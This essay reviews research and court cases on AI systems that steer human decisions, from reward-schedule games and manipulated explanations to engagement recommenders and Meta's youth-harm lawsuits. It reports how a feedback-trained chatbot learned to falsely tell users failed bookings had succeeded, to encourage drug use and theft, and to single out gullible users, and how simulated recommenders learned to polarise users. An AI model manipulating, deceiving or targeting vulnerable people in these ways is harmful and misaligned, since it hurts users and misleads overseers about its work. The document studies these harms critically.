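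Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, instead credit the psychological principle that people are drawn to regular patterns. Two of them had entered the contest with RaCaS, an algorithm based on this principle. *Behind RaCaS* recounts that they came to the idea while testing schedules on colleagues, who kept saying they had figured out the logic.

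RaCaS rewards repeated choices of the target in a pattern that slowly changes. At first it rewards every second choice of the target, then every third, then every fourth and, in the middle of the game, every fifth. If the player tries the other option, the pattern stops until they commit to the target again. RaCaS places rewards on the other option when the player is about to complete a step in the pattern and is unlikely to switch, and leaves the rest for the end. Its 262 players chose the target 69.8% of the time, more than the players of any other entry in either track.

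The two conclusions mostly concern different tracks. Since RaCaS beat everything, the CATIE schedule can only have been the best of the static ones. It was fixed in advance for all players, whereas RaCaS could use each player's choices to detect whether they were committed or wavering. A dynamic program can also follow a fixed schedule, so the best dynamic program is at least as good as the best static one. RaCaS's lead over the CATIE schedule therefore doesn't prove that its principle was better than the CATIE model.

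The static track was also closer than the university's account suggests. The RaCaS team's best static schedule relied only on intuitions, such as rewarding early choices of the target and hiding the other option's rewards behind the target's. It achieved about 64%, which *Behind RaCaS* reports was not significantly below the winner. Both accounts could be true if the organisers compared the winner with intuitive schedules in general, some of which may have been much worse.

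Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary, which used people's choices as RaCaS did, reached 70% under the same rule about rewards. The two never competed directly and were tested on different groups of people, but the adversary, a small network trained only on records of choices, steered people about as much as RaCaS, a hand-written program based on an idea about what people enjoy.

RaCaS counts choices and rewards, and the understanding of what people value came from its designers. Its success may be evidence that such understanding helps to steer people, but the designers may be wrong about why it works. They admit that a wish for control or a dislike of uncertainty could explain the result equally well. A less psychological explanation is that people who rarely try the other option rarely find its rewards, so it looks worse than it is, and they try it even less.

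### What the players lost

Players were trying to earn as many cents as they could, but RaCaS cost a typical player at least three cents. Under RaCaS, players earned about 25 cents in bonuses on average, no more than they could expect from choosing at random. Under the other algorithms, players who divided their choices fairly evenly averaged 30.6 cents, and the rest averaged 28.6.

Among RaCaS's players, those who split their choices fairly evenly between the two options earned 28 cents, and those who favoured one option earned 24.6 cents. The second group often missed rewards that had accumulated on the other option by the last few turns, when players still willing to explore could collect them.

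The financial loss is trivial, but it is a fair example of harm without a hostile aim. The contest scored algorithms on how often people chose the target, not on how much people earned, and the algorithm that steered people best was among those that paid them least.

### Explanations that lead people to unfair decisions

In these games, steering harms the person being steered. It can also harm someone else. For example, *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, NeurIPS 2024) tested whether altering the explanations given with an AI system's recommendations could push people towards particular decisions.

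In four tasks, people judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was biased, and whether a text was toxic. In the reoffending task, for example, they saw a profile, the AI's prediction, and scores showing how much each detail, such as the number of earlier crimes, had contributed to the prediction.

Li and Yin first collected decisions from between 42 and 80 people per task, each of whom judged 15 cases. They used these to train a two-layer neural network to predict whether someone would decide yes or no. Its accuracy ranged from 65% to 79%. A second program then started from random scores and adjusted them until the network predicted the decision that the researchers wanted. Writing x for the case, m for the AI's recommendation and e′ for the new explanation, it looked for the e′ that maximises

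P(wanted decision | x, m, e′),

provided that the scores in e′ still added up to support m. The AI's recommendation stayed the same. The program had no access to the AI's workings, so the new explanations had no connection with how the AI had actually reached its predictions.

In the hostile version, the researchers wanted people to predict that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not, that men earned more than $50,000 and women less, and so on. They compared people who saw explanations meant to produce these predictions with people who saw ordinary ones. In the reoffending task, a false positive means predicting that someone will reoffend who doesn't. The gap between groups in false positives widened significantly in the reoffending and income tasks, and marginally in the toxicity task. In the biased-text task, where the groups were Democratic and Republican texts,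 the gap in false negatives widened instead. The manipulation had some effect in every task, but the results don't show that it made people less fair by every measure.

People who saw the false explanations rated them about as useful, transparent and trustworthy as other people rated the ordinary ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to notice anything wrong. That is plausible, but the survey asked for general ratings, which is a weaker test than asking people whether they suspected tampering.

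Li and Yin also used the same networks to help people answer correctly. They estimated the right answer in each case with a separate method that combines human and AI judgements, then chose explanations that would lead people to it. Accuracy improved significantly in three tasks but didn't improve in the toxicity task, where people already got more than 80% of cases right. As in the trust game, the researchers changed only which decisions they wanted people to make. The networks needed no information about what participants cared about or about the interests of the defendants, who weren't taking part.

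### Who is easiest to steer

Averages hide large differences between RaCaS's players, some of whom chose the target almost every time while others hardly favoured it. In *Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 workshop paper, George, Iyer and colleagues try to predict these differences from how people behave before anyone steers them.

George and colleagues describe each person with a recurrent network of only four units and look for its *fixed points*, the states it settles into if the same thing keeps happening. One fixed point is the preference a player reaches after a long run of unrewarded choices. In a game with two options and no adversary, this point was at −0.24 in log-odds, a probability of about 44%. With an adversary, it was at +1.11, or about 75%. They conclude that the adversary changes the whole pattern of people's responses, so that a player may keep favouring an option even when it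 is no longer rewarded.

They also report that a person's fixed points before the manipulation predict how susceptible that person will be, with a correlation of −0.60. The roughly 36% of people who resisted had started out nearly indifferent between the options. If the result holds up, a company could use ordinary records of people's behaviour to find the easiest targets. However, some of the correlation may be an artefact. If susceptibility means the change from a person's starting point, people whose starting point was underestimated will tend to show a large rise, even if the adversary affects everyone equally.

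George and colleagues propose using the method to protect users. An auditor would fit a small network to each user's records and raise an alarm if the fixed point drifted outside the normal range. The audit could detect that something had changed people's behaviour, but not whether the change was bad for them, because the fixed point would also drift for a subscriber who came to love a much-improved service.

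### Models fitted to one person

The networks in most of these experiments learned from groups of people, but Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, fitted models to individuals and steered people's perception rather than their choices. They generated thousands of ambiguous handwritten digits, such as one that some people read as a 3 and others as a 5, and collected 116,715 judgements from 246 people. Training image-recognition models on the whole group's answers raised the models' accuracy on such images by about 20 percentage points. Further training on one person's answers added about five points for that person, and improved accuracy for 241 of the 246 people.

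They then took the models of two people and generated images that one model read as, say, a 3 and the other as a 7. The two people disagreed about these images in the intended way significantly more often than with a random baseline. The models could hardly have used information about anyone's desires, since the task was only to read a number.

Language models can take in far more about a person, and several recent projects have tried to use them to forecast individuals. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) trains a language model to read what someone did in one experiment and predict what they will do in a different one. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) asks a model to play a particular participant and predict how they will rate a message, given their profile and up to seven of their earlier ratings. *PRISM-X* (2026) tests whether people prefer models fine-tuned to their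 own earlier feedback. These projects concern forecasting and preference, but an optimiser could use such forecasts to choose a message for each person.

A company might not gain much yet from choosing messages by consulting "digital twins", which are language models that imitate specific people. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) cites a study by Peng and colleagues in which the twins' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with those of the people they imitated, across 164 outcomes. Messages chosen this way might suit people in general but would often miss what was distinctive about each person.

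The clearest result outside the laboratory comes from a benign experiment. In *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent 233 students in Beijing dormitories weekly messages about their electricity and hot water use. One group received a text report, another received the report as an image, and a third received the image with suggestions from a language model. The model was given each student's profile, answers to a psychological survey, recent consumption and comments on earlier messages. Over five weeks, the third group used 0.56 kilowatt-hours less electricity per room each day than the text group, and its saving rate was 18.3 percentage points higher. The saving on hot water was smaller and could have been due to chance.

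The other two groups received no suggestions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of personalised advice from that of advice in general. Generic tips might have worked just as well. The system also had no network trained to forecast people's responses, like the one Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary was trained against. The experiment does show that messages written by a language model can change people's behaviour for weeks, in a setting where they have habits and real reasons to want a hot shower. The researchers measured success without considering whether the students wanted to use less electricity.

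### Small stakes and unfamiliar conditions

Nearly all the participants were online workers doing a short task for strangers. Dezfouli and colleagues paid each person 40 cents, plus a cent for each smiley face or each unit earned in the trust game. The contest paid 40 cents plus a cent for each reward. Li and Yin offered $1.20, plus a dollar for high accuracy. With so little to gain, people may not have thought hard about their choices, and they might be harder to steer when a loan or a job depends on the outcome.

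The games are also unusually easy to control. A player has no reason to prefer one square to the other, can't ask a friend for advice and sees only what the program shows. Carla, by contrast, has opinions about her subscription, and her bank can block the payment. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues point out that attempts to influence people outside such games often fail. They cite an analysis of many studies of *nudges*, which are small changes in how choices are presented. After correcting for the tendency to publish only successes, the analysis estimated an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 1.16 for RaCaS. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues accept that RaCaS might have a weaker effect in everyday life, but add that they chose many of its details arbitrarily, so a better version could be stronger.

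A further difficulty is that the network learns from people whom nobody is steering, while the adversary puts players in situations that those people rarely met. The adversary therefore causes the kind of distribution shift that Lucas warned economists about. Its search for the highest score may also favour situations in which the network is wrong, because an error that overstates the player's loyalty raises the predicted score. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small partly to limit such errors.

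If people don't respond as intended, the researchers also suggest adding the new responses to the data, retraining the network and the adversary, and trying again. They expect this to work often, though they haven't proved that it will. Researchers have to recruit and pay more participants for each round, while a company that steers its customers every day already collects the necessary data.

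## Simulations of systems that learn users' preferences and biases

Dezfouli and colleagues could count how often their players chose the target, but they could not check what each player really wanted. In a simulation, the programmer decides in advance what each simulated person wants.

### A thousand videos a day

Gorman and Armstrong simulated a recommender that offers a user one video a day and scores a point if the user watches it to the end. Each day it chooses from 1,000 new videos. Ten numbers between 0 and 1 describe each video. Five stand for things people enjoy, such as the genre and the storyline, and five for tricks that keep people watching, such as cliffhangers. Each user has ten matching numbers, five for preferences and five for *irrationalities*, which measure how susceptible the user is to each trick.

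Let d_R be the distance between the video and the user on the five preference features, and d_p the distance on the five irrationality features. Then

chance of watching to the end = exp(−d_R² − d_p²)

benefit to the user = 10 − 100 d_R².

A benefit of zero means that a video is worth as much to the user as whatever they would otherwise have done with the time, so watching a video with d_R² above 0.1 leaves them worse off. Suppose Ana is choosing between two videos one evening.

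| Video | d_R² | d_p² | Chance that she watches it | Benefit if she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good film with a slow opening | 0.05 | 0.5 | 58% | +5 |
| A gossip show full of cliffhangers | 0.2 | 0.1 | 74% | −10 |

The recommender picks the gossip show, because it scores points only for watching.

Gorman and Armstrong compared four recommenders of this kind with an "aligned" one that always picks the video closest to the user's preferences. The four differed only in what they knew at the start. Gorman and Armstrong averaged the results over 150 users.

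| What the recommender knows at the start | Videos watched | Average benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | under 40% at first, then rising | negative, between the next two |
| Preferences only | between "nothing" and "both" | the least negative, but worsens with time |
| Irrationalities only | the same as for preferences only | the most negative, but improves with time |
| Both | about 77% | about −2.4 |
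| Aligned recommender | about 46% | about +3 |

The formulas explain most of these figures. A 77% chance of watching means that d_R² and d_p² add up to about 0.26. The formula for watching depends on both in the same way, so each should be about 0.13. The benefit of a watched video is then 10 − 13 = −3, and 77% of that is −2.3, close to the reported figure. The aligned recommender ignores the tricks, so its videos match a user's weaknesses only by luck. If all the numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this lowers the chance of watching to about 47%.

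### Is it worse for a system to know biases than values?

Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for an AI to learn people's irrationalities than their values. They argue that an AI has to offer people something they want if it has learned only their values, but has to exploit their weaknesses if it has learned only those.

The simulation adds little to this argument. If we swapped the names of the two groups of features, every recommender except the aligned one would make the same choices. Five of the features count as "preferences" only because of the benefit formula, which these four recommenders never use. Matching a user's preferences benefits the user by definition, so a system that can match only preferences will do less harm.

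The size of the harm also depends on the number 10 in the benefit formula, which reflects how good the user's alternatives are. Raising it to 20 would add 10 to the benefit of every watched video. The recommender with full knowledge would then give its users −2.4 + 0.77 × 10 = +5.3, and the aligned one 3 + 0.46 × 10 = +7.6. Both would leave users better off on average, although some watched videos would still do harm. At 40, the recommender with full knowledge, which maximises watching, would be better for users than the aligned one (about 21 against 17), because its users would gain more from watching more often than they lost from the poorer match to their preferences. But the model assumes that the tricks themselves do no damage. Gorman and Armstrong point out that people may dislike being exploited, which would strengthen their conclusion.

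Other results depend less on these choices. The aligned recommender needs information only about a user's preferences. The recommender with full knowledge has this information too, but still leaves its users worse off because it has a different objective. It is a very simple version of Bensinger's genie, which knows what people want and doesn't care.

The recommender that starts with no knowledge is more realistic. It generates 1,000 random simulated users and gives the most weight to those who would have watched and skipped the same videos as the real user. Over time, it behaves increasingly like the recommender with full knowledge. It never needs to identify which five of its ten numbers are preferences, because all ten affect its forecasts in the same way. It therefore encodes information about what users want, but cannot use it to determine what is good for them.

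Gorman and Armstrong recommend that an AI learn values directly instead of learning biases first and then inferring values from behaviour. This is easy in the simulation because the programmer gives the AI the five correct numbers. A real company would need normative assumptions to get those numbers, as Gorman and Armstrong's entropy inequality implies.

### Recommenders that polarise their users

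Unlike the users in this model, those simulated by Kasirzadeh and Evans, whose definition of user tampering appeared earlier, can change. Their recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time, and earns a point for each click. One of the five users, called "strong left", starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds.

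The researchers added one rule about how people change. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, their chance of clicking on left-wing articles rises by some factor, to at most 75%, and the reverse happens for right-wing users. They based the rule on studies which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can make people more polarised.

Suppose that the factor is 1.2. If the recommender shows the strong-left user only left-wing articles, it can expect 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. If it shows four right-wing articles first, the chance of a click on a left-wing one rises to the 75% limit, since 0.4 × 1.2⁴ is about 0.83. It can then expect

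4 × 0.1 + 26 × 0.75 = 19.9 clicks.

A recommender trained by Q-learning learned this strategy on its own. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it tested a left-wing user with centrist and left-wing articles. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, although the user rarely clicked on them, and after that mostly left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and didn't use the strategy on the centrist because the rule didn't apply to centrists. It treated four users who were not part of its training in the same way. Its only input was six counts: how many articles it had shown from each source, and how many of those the user had clicked on.

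The researchers also tried a simple alternative that makes ten random recommendations and then sticks with whichever source has done best. It got a similar number of clicks. They conclude that the recommender learned to tamper even though a harmless strategy would have done about as well. But about three of the ten random recommendations come from the opposing side, so the alternative probably polarised its users too, by accident.

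The simulation shows that an ordinary learning method can discover how to change people when doing so improves its results. It can't show how often changing people would improve results in reality, because the researchers wrote the rule that makes this happen in the simulation. They say their model is highly simplified.

### Whose preferences should count?

When a recommender changes people's tastes, it is harder to judge whether it has served them well, because they may end up enjoying what it gives them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, judged each recommender by three sets of preferences: those users had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The third set is a rough estimate of how people's tastes would change without a recommender.

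Their simulated users drift towards tastes that are easier to satisfy, following a rule adapted from an economic theory of how people choose their preferences. Users with some tastes also choose less randomly, which makes them easier to keep engaged. The team compared a short-sighted recommender, which considers only the next choice, with a far-sighted one trained by reinforcement learning.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by starting preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
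|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted, also scored on the other two measures | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender scored highest of the three on the usual measure, engagement under users' current preferences. Judged by the preferences users started with, its recommendations had slightly negative value. It had moved almost all users to the same small range of tastes. The short-sighted recommender did this too, though less strongly. Adding the other two measures to the far-sighted recommender's objective reduced its engagement by about 30% but made it do far better on both.

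These results support an earlier argument by Stuart Russell, one of the paper's authors, that such systems would learn to make people more predictable. But Carroll and colleagues admit that they chose the conditions so that a far-sighted recommender would manipulate its users, and that real settings may differ.

The researchers also tested whether a company could detect such shifts in users' preferences before releasing a recommender. They trained a predictor on records of what 7,500 simulated users had been offered and had chosen. It inferred the users' preferences almost as well as a method given the true rules by which those preferences changed. It overestimated the manipulative recommender's total score on the three measures, at 8.91 instead of 6.33, but correctly ranked the penalised version higher.

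This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the researchers gave the predictor a formula for how preferences lead to choices, which amounts to assuming a planner. A slightly wrong formula worked nearly as well. Their penalty also relies on a normative assumption, that any large departure from a person's old tastes is suspicious. It would penalise a recommender for leading someone to discover and love opera.

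Even a weak influence can matter if it always pushes in the same direction. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) reports simulations in which an AI drastically changed people's values although its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences on them. One possible explanation is that random pushes largely cancel out, while steady ones add up. After 400 random pushes of size 1, a person has typically moved about √400 = 20 units. A steady push of 0.05 also moves them 20 units in 400 steps, and after that it moves them further than the random pushes typically do.

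The sum comes out differently if people drift back toward their original views. If they lose a tenth of the accumulated shift at each step, for example, a steady push of 0.05 can never move them more than 0.5 units. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher, 2025) models users who notice that their opinions are shifting, consume fewer recommendations and gradually return to their original views. Under certain conditions, the recommendations eventually stop affecting such a user's opinion directly. Whether a simulated recommender transforms its users or hardly affects them can therefore depend on the single assumption that people drift back.

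### Chatbots trained to please simulated users

Unlike these recommenders, which could only choose from a list, a language model can write whatever will please a particular person. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users played by language models. In each round, the chatbot held thousands of conversations, and a simulated user rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth as if users had given them a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as if users had given them a thumbs-down, then trained the chatbot on both before the next round.

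The chatbot was a small, safety-trained Llama model, and at first it behaved well in nearly every case. Within a few rounds it began to encourage users who wanted approval for taking drugs or stealing. In another setting it had to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users gave poor ratings when it mentioned the error, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded.

In these first experiments, every user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then made most users in the therapy conversations sensible and only a few gullible. Even when only 2% were gullible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others good advice. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, the team suggests that this probably depends on the number of vulnerable users in the data, not their share. If so, a service with 100 million users could learn to target a very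 small minority.

A chatbot can target people in this way only if it can recognise them. Suppose a harmful reply gains as much from a gullible user as it loses from a sensible one. If 2% of users are gullible, the reply gains more than it loses on average only when the user shows a sign that is at least 49 times as common among gullible users as among sensible ones. The researchers supplied very clear signs in notes saying, for example, that a user trusted the chatbot too much.

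The signs didn't have to describe a weakness. In a test where half the users were gullible, the notes differed only in saying that gullible users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to use this difference even faster. When there were no notes and both groups opened with identical messages, the chatbot had to use the rest of the conversation to tell them apart. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gullible users, but also in 20% of conversations with other users.

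These results count against the reassurance that a manipulative AI would treat people well because it understands them. When the researchers asked a trained chatbot whether recommending drug use was ever excusable, it said no. It had a usable grasp of what is good for people, but training had taught it to act against that understanding with some users. When the researchers had it write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always claimed that the harmful advice was for the user's own good. In one case it was told that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die from taking methamphetamine, and it concluded that the doctors were wrong.

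Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. In the therapy conversations, adding ordinary safety examples improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests but barely reduced the harm, even when those examples made up most of the training data. The researchers also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the data. This stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot began talking users out of them instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

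Williams and colleagues accept that parts of their set-up are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that never works, and that they tested no real users. They argue that this doesn't matter much, since a few real people rewarding harmful answers would be enough. That is a fair defence of the claim that such targeting could happen, but it doesn't show how much harm to expect.

### Hearts from real users

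Meta has since trained a chatbot on the reactions of real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, began with a narrow predictor that forecasts only whether someone will put a heart on a reply. About one message in a thousand gets a heart. In a test on ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the predictor's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts.

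They then trained new versions to earn hearts as well as to be helpful and safe. The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them from real users but scored lower on helpfulness and safety. Users often give a heart as they say goodbye, and models trained too heavily on the predictor began to add farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!". The predictor also gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely reward a chatbot for saying no.

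This is a mild form of the behaviour that the simulations predicted. The optimiser found a pattern that attracts hearts, whether or not it helps anyone. An extra farewell is harmless, though, and an average over all users can't show whether a few vulnerable ones received worse advice.

### How lifelike are simulated people?

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, checked one of their simulations against real people. They trained two small language models to write sales pitches, election messages and social-media posts that would win over an audience of 20 characters played by GPT-4o-mini. In the sales task, one trained version of a Llama model won 55.9% of its contests against the untrained model. Real people preferred the trained model's pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, so the simulation predicted the overall result almost exactly.

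Dishonesty generally, but not always, increased with training. The share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for one model but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for the other. In the sales task, the share of the Llama model's pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. This rise is far too small to explain why customers preferred the new pitches, so the extra deception was mostly a by-product of the training.

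One of the two training methods also taught the models to predict what the audience would think of each message, so they learned from the audience's reasons as well as its choices. Their objective was still to win over the audience, and the added training made them slightly more persuasive on average but no more honest.

Other research suggests that language models can imitate people well enough to train such systems. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025) used language models to generate data on how people respond to a programme for changing health habits. Systems trained on these data did better than simple baselines, and the data were about as useful as predictions made by human raters. *SimUSER* (2025) showed 50 simulated film fans only action and horror films, and after more than 20 pages of recommendations they tended to rate those genres higher. Psychologists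 have found the same effect of repeated exposure in people. But language models are trained on a great deal of psychology, so reproducing a well-known finding is weaker evidence that they can imitate people than correctly predicting a new one.

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that a simulation's results depend strongly on how researchers build it. Experiments on real platforms avoid this problem, but *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) says that they tend to be short and that the platforms' rules restrict them.

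One such choice is to divide users into the vulnerable and the sensible, as Williams and colleagues did. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that people's compliance with a language model varied with how it framed its message, even when the tasks were comparable. Appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects, and some of these effects were still present a week later. The paper concludes that vulnerability is not necessarily a fixed trait. If so, a simulation in which 2% of users are vulnerable may miss many of the people at risk, because someone who would ignore bad advice on most days might follow it after losing a job.

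## Harm from deployed systems that predict a few human actions

Williams and colleagues simulated their gullible users, but the companies that run social networks and chatbots have real ones, and years of records of what they click on and approve of. Hospitals have similar records of how much their patients' care costs. These companies and hospitals all use narrow predictors to act on such records, and some people have come to harm, although it is often hard to tell how much the predictor contributed.

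### Ranking tweets by predicted engagement

A social network has far more posts to show than anyone has time to read, so it has to rank them. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) did this by forecasting ten things a user might do with a tweet, such as retweeting it, replying to it or lingering on it for at least two minutes. In its simplest form, a ranker of this kind gives each tweet

score = w₁ × P(retweet) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(lingering) + …,

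where the company chooses the weights w. A forecast that someone will reply doesn't distinguish a furious reply from a delighted one.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the tweets this ranking selected with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who each installed a browser extension that hid the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them and recorded them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed, which a purely chronological feed would have shown. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. The chronological feed already reflected their choice of whom to follow, so differences between the two feeds came from the ranking.

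The audit randomized only the order of the tweets. Everyone rated both feeds, and nobody spent weeks with either one, so the audit can show what the ranking selected and how people immediately reacted, but not how it changed them over time. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, which measure how much the answers typically vary. Researchers usually consider 0.2 a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

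| | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

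Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. On political subjects, then, the ranking held people's attention with tweets they said they wanted less. But they slightly preferred the tweets it chose overall, which made them feel a little happier as well as angrier.

Milli and colleagues expected the ranked feed to make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms choose rankings that bring people back. This was the only one of their five hypotheses that the evidence didn't support. It is an easy mistake, similar to inferring that Carla must like her streaming service because she keeps paying for it.

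The researchers also built a third feed for each person from the same twenty or so tweets, putting first the ones that person had said they wanted. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mostly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Some of those readers might also want, on reflection, to be fair to their opponents, and deciding which wish a feed should serve requires a normative assumption. When a reader wanted several tweets equally, choosing the less hostile ones instead of picking at random greatly reduced the hostility without making the feed more one-sided. With only about twenty tweets per person, the researchers couldn't test how either method would work on a whole platform.

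The ranking system had little information about what users wanted, because platforms seldom ask. Platforms learn some of this from surveys and from buttons such as "Do not recommend", but they have far more data on clicks and replies. The information wasn't especially hard to get, since the audit collected it by asking one extra question about each tweet.

### Do ranked feeds change people?

There is good evidence against the strongest claims about ranking. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram by Guess and others, which found that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on people's hostility to the other political party between two weeks and three months after the experiments began. Studies of YouTube found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. This suggests that many of them were looking for such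 material, whereas many people had once believed that YouTube's recommendations drew viewers into ever more extreme videos.

Experiments of this kind can miss effects on the platform as a whole. If a ranking rewards angry posts, people may learn to write more of them, and someone who switches to a chronological feed for three months will still see those posts. Comparing individual users won't show whether this effect is large or negligible.

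More recent experiments have changed which posts people see without the platforms' cooperation. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes one that used a browser extension to move up or down posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democracy. Moving them up increased people's dislike of the other party, and moving them down reduced it. The paper also reports its own controlled experiment, in which personalising a ranking and rewarding engagement together made the audience more polarised and led it to more extreme material.

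The largest of these tests, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), recruited 9,386 adult social-media users in the months before the American election of November 2024. It tried five alternative rankers, four designed to reduce polarisation and one to teach people more about the news. Three outcomes changed significantly: polarisation, how often people had good experiences on the platforms, and how long they were active there. The paper's full title describes this as reducing polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement". Survey responses fell from 5,700 just before the election to 3,739 in January as people dropped out, so the later results depend on those who stayed.

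These findings are compatible with the null results on Facebook and Instagram. Switching off a ranking changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out, whereas the newer experiments targeted the posts most likely to matter. If a feed can be less polarising and hold people's attention just as well, then polarisation is probably a by-product of engagement ranking rather than how it holds attention. That fits Christiano's comparison of Facebook's feed to a toaster. It also means that platforms could remove some of the harm without losing people's attention, if they measured that harm.

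### Meta in court

In March 2026, a jury in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, found 75,000 violations of a state law against unfair trade practices. It imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. This part of the case was about whether Meta had misled young people about the risks of its platforms, so the penalty doesn't measure the harm done by its rankings.

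A judge then decided whether the platforms were a public nuisance. The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) describe a harm that depends on prediction. According to the court, Meta's algorithms recommend children's accounts to adult sexual predators, and predators' accounts to children, if they predict that this is likely to lead to engagement. In June 2019, Meta's tests found that people who followed minors' accounts got recommendations for similar accounts. An internal document from that month reported that teenagers made up 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers". In 2020, an employee wrote that a feature that suggests new contacts was responsible for 80% of the improper connections between adults and minors.

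Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that "the product is very good at connecting people with interests", including an interest in little girls. In such a case, the system correctly predicts that the adult will engage with the girls' accounts, and a more accurate predictor would find more of them. The system predicts what the adult will click on without representing what the child wants. Much like the defendants in Li and Yin's experiment, the child is not the person being steered but can still suffer from the result.

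Meta also studied the users whose behaviour it was predicting. An internal document from August 2022 estimated that 18.3% of the teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed signs of problematic use, and that 7.4% used it so late at night that they probably lost sleep. A ranker that scores only engagement treats a session at two in the morning as a success, whether the teenager is enjoying it or wishes they could stop. Meta had looked into this difference, but at least on the court's account, what it learned had too little influence on the product.

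These findings are weaker evidence about prediction than they may seem. According to Prothom Alo's *Meta ordered to pay $567m in US over ‘public nuisance’ child harm*, the judge criticised autoplay, infinite scrolling, "like" counts, push notifications and algorithmic recommendations. Only the recommendations clearly rely on forecasts of behaviour. Infinite scrolling needs no predictor, and one of Meta's presentations connected notifications to time spent with only a row of arrows, from fewer notifications to fewer sessions to less time.

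The causes of the wider crisis are also hard to separate. The First Judicial District Court found that problematic social-media use is a cause of poor mental health among New Mexico's young people. Major depressive episodes among them more than doubled between 2013–14 and 2022–23, but the rise alone can't show which of the many changes in teenagers' lives caused it. Both sides also produced evidence that genes, families, neighbourhoods and social conditions shape mental health, and the court noted that the state's children are especially exposed to poverty, abuse and violence.

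The judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund to reduce the harm and to limit some features for children, but refused the state's request to redesign the recommendation algorithms, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026). Meta said it would appeal. In a separate case in Los Angeles, a young woman said she had been addicted to Meta's and YouTube's platforms since childhood and that this had damaged her mental health. A jury found both companies liable and awarded $6 million. A judge declined to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Both companies appealed in July, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

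In August 2026, Meta settled with most American states during another trial, agreeing to pay up to $17 billion over ten years. On average, each year's payment would be less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). A federal judge approved the deal the same day (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). The settlement ended the trial before the jury could decide the states' claims. Thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue (EPIC, 2026, *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms*).

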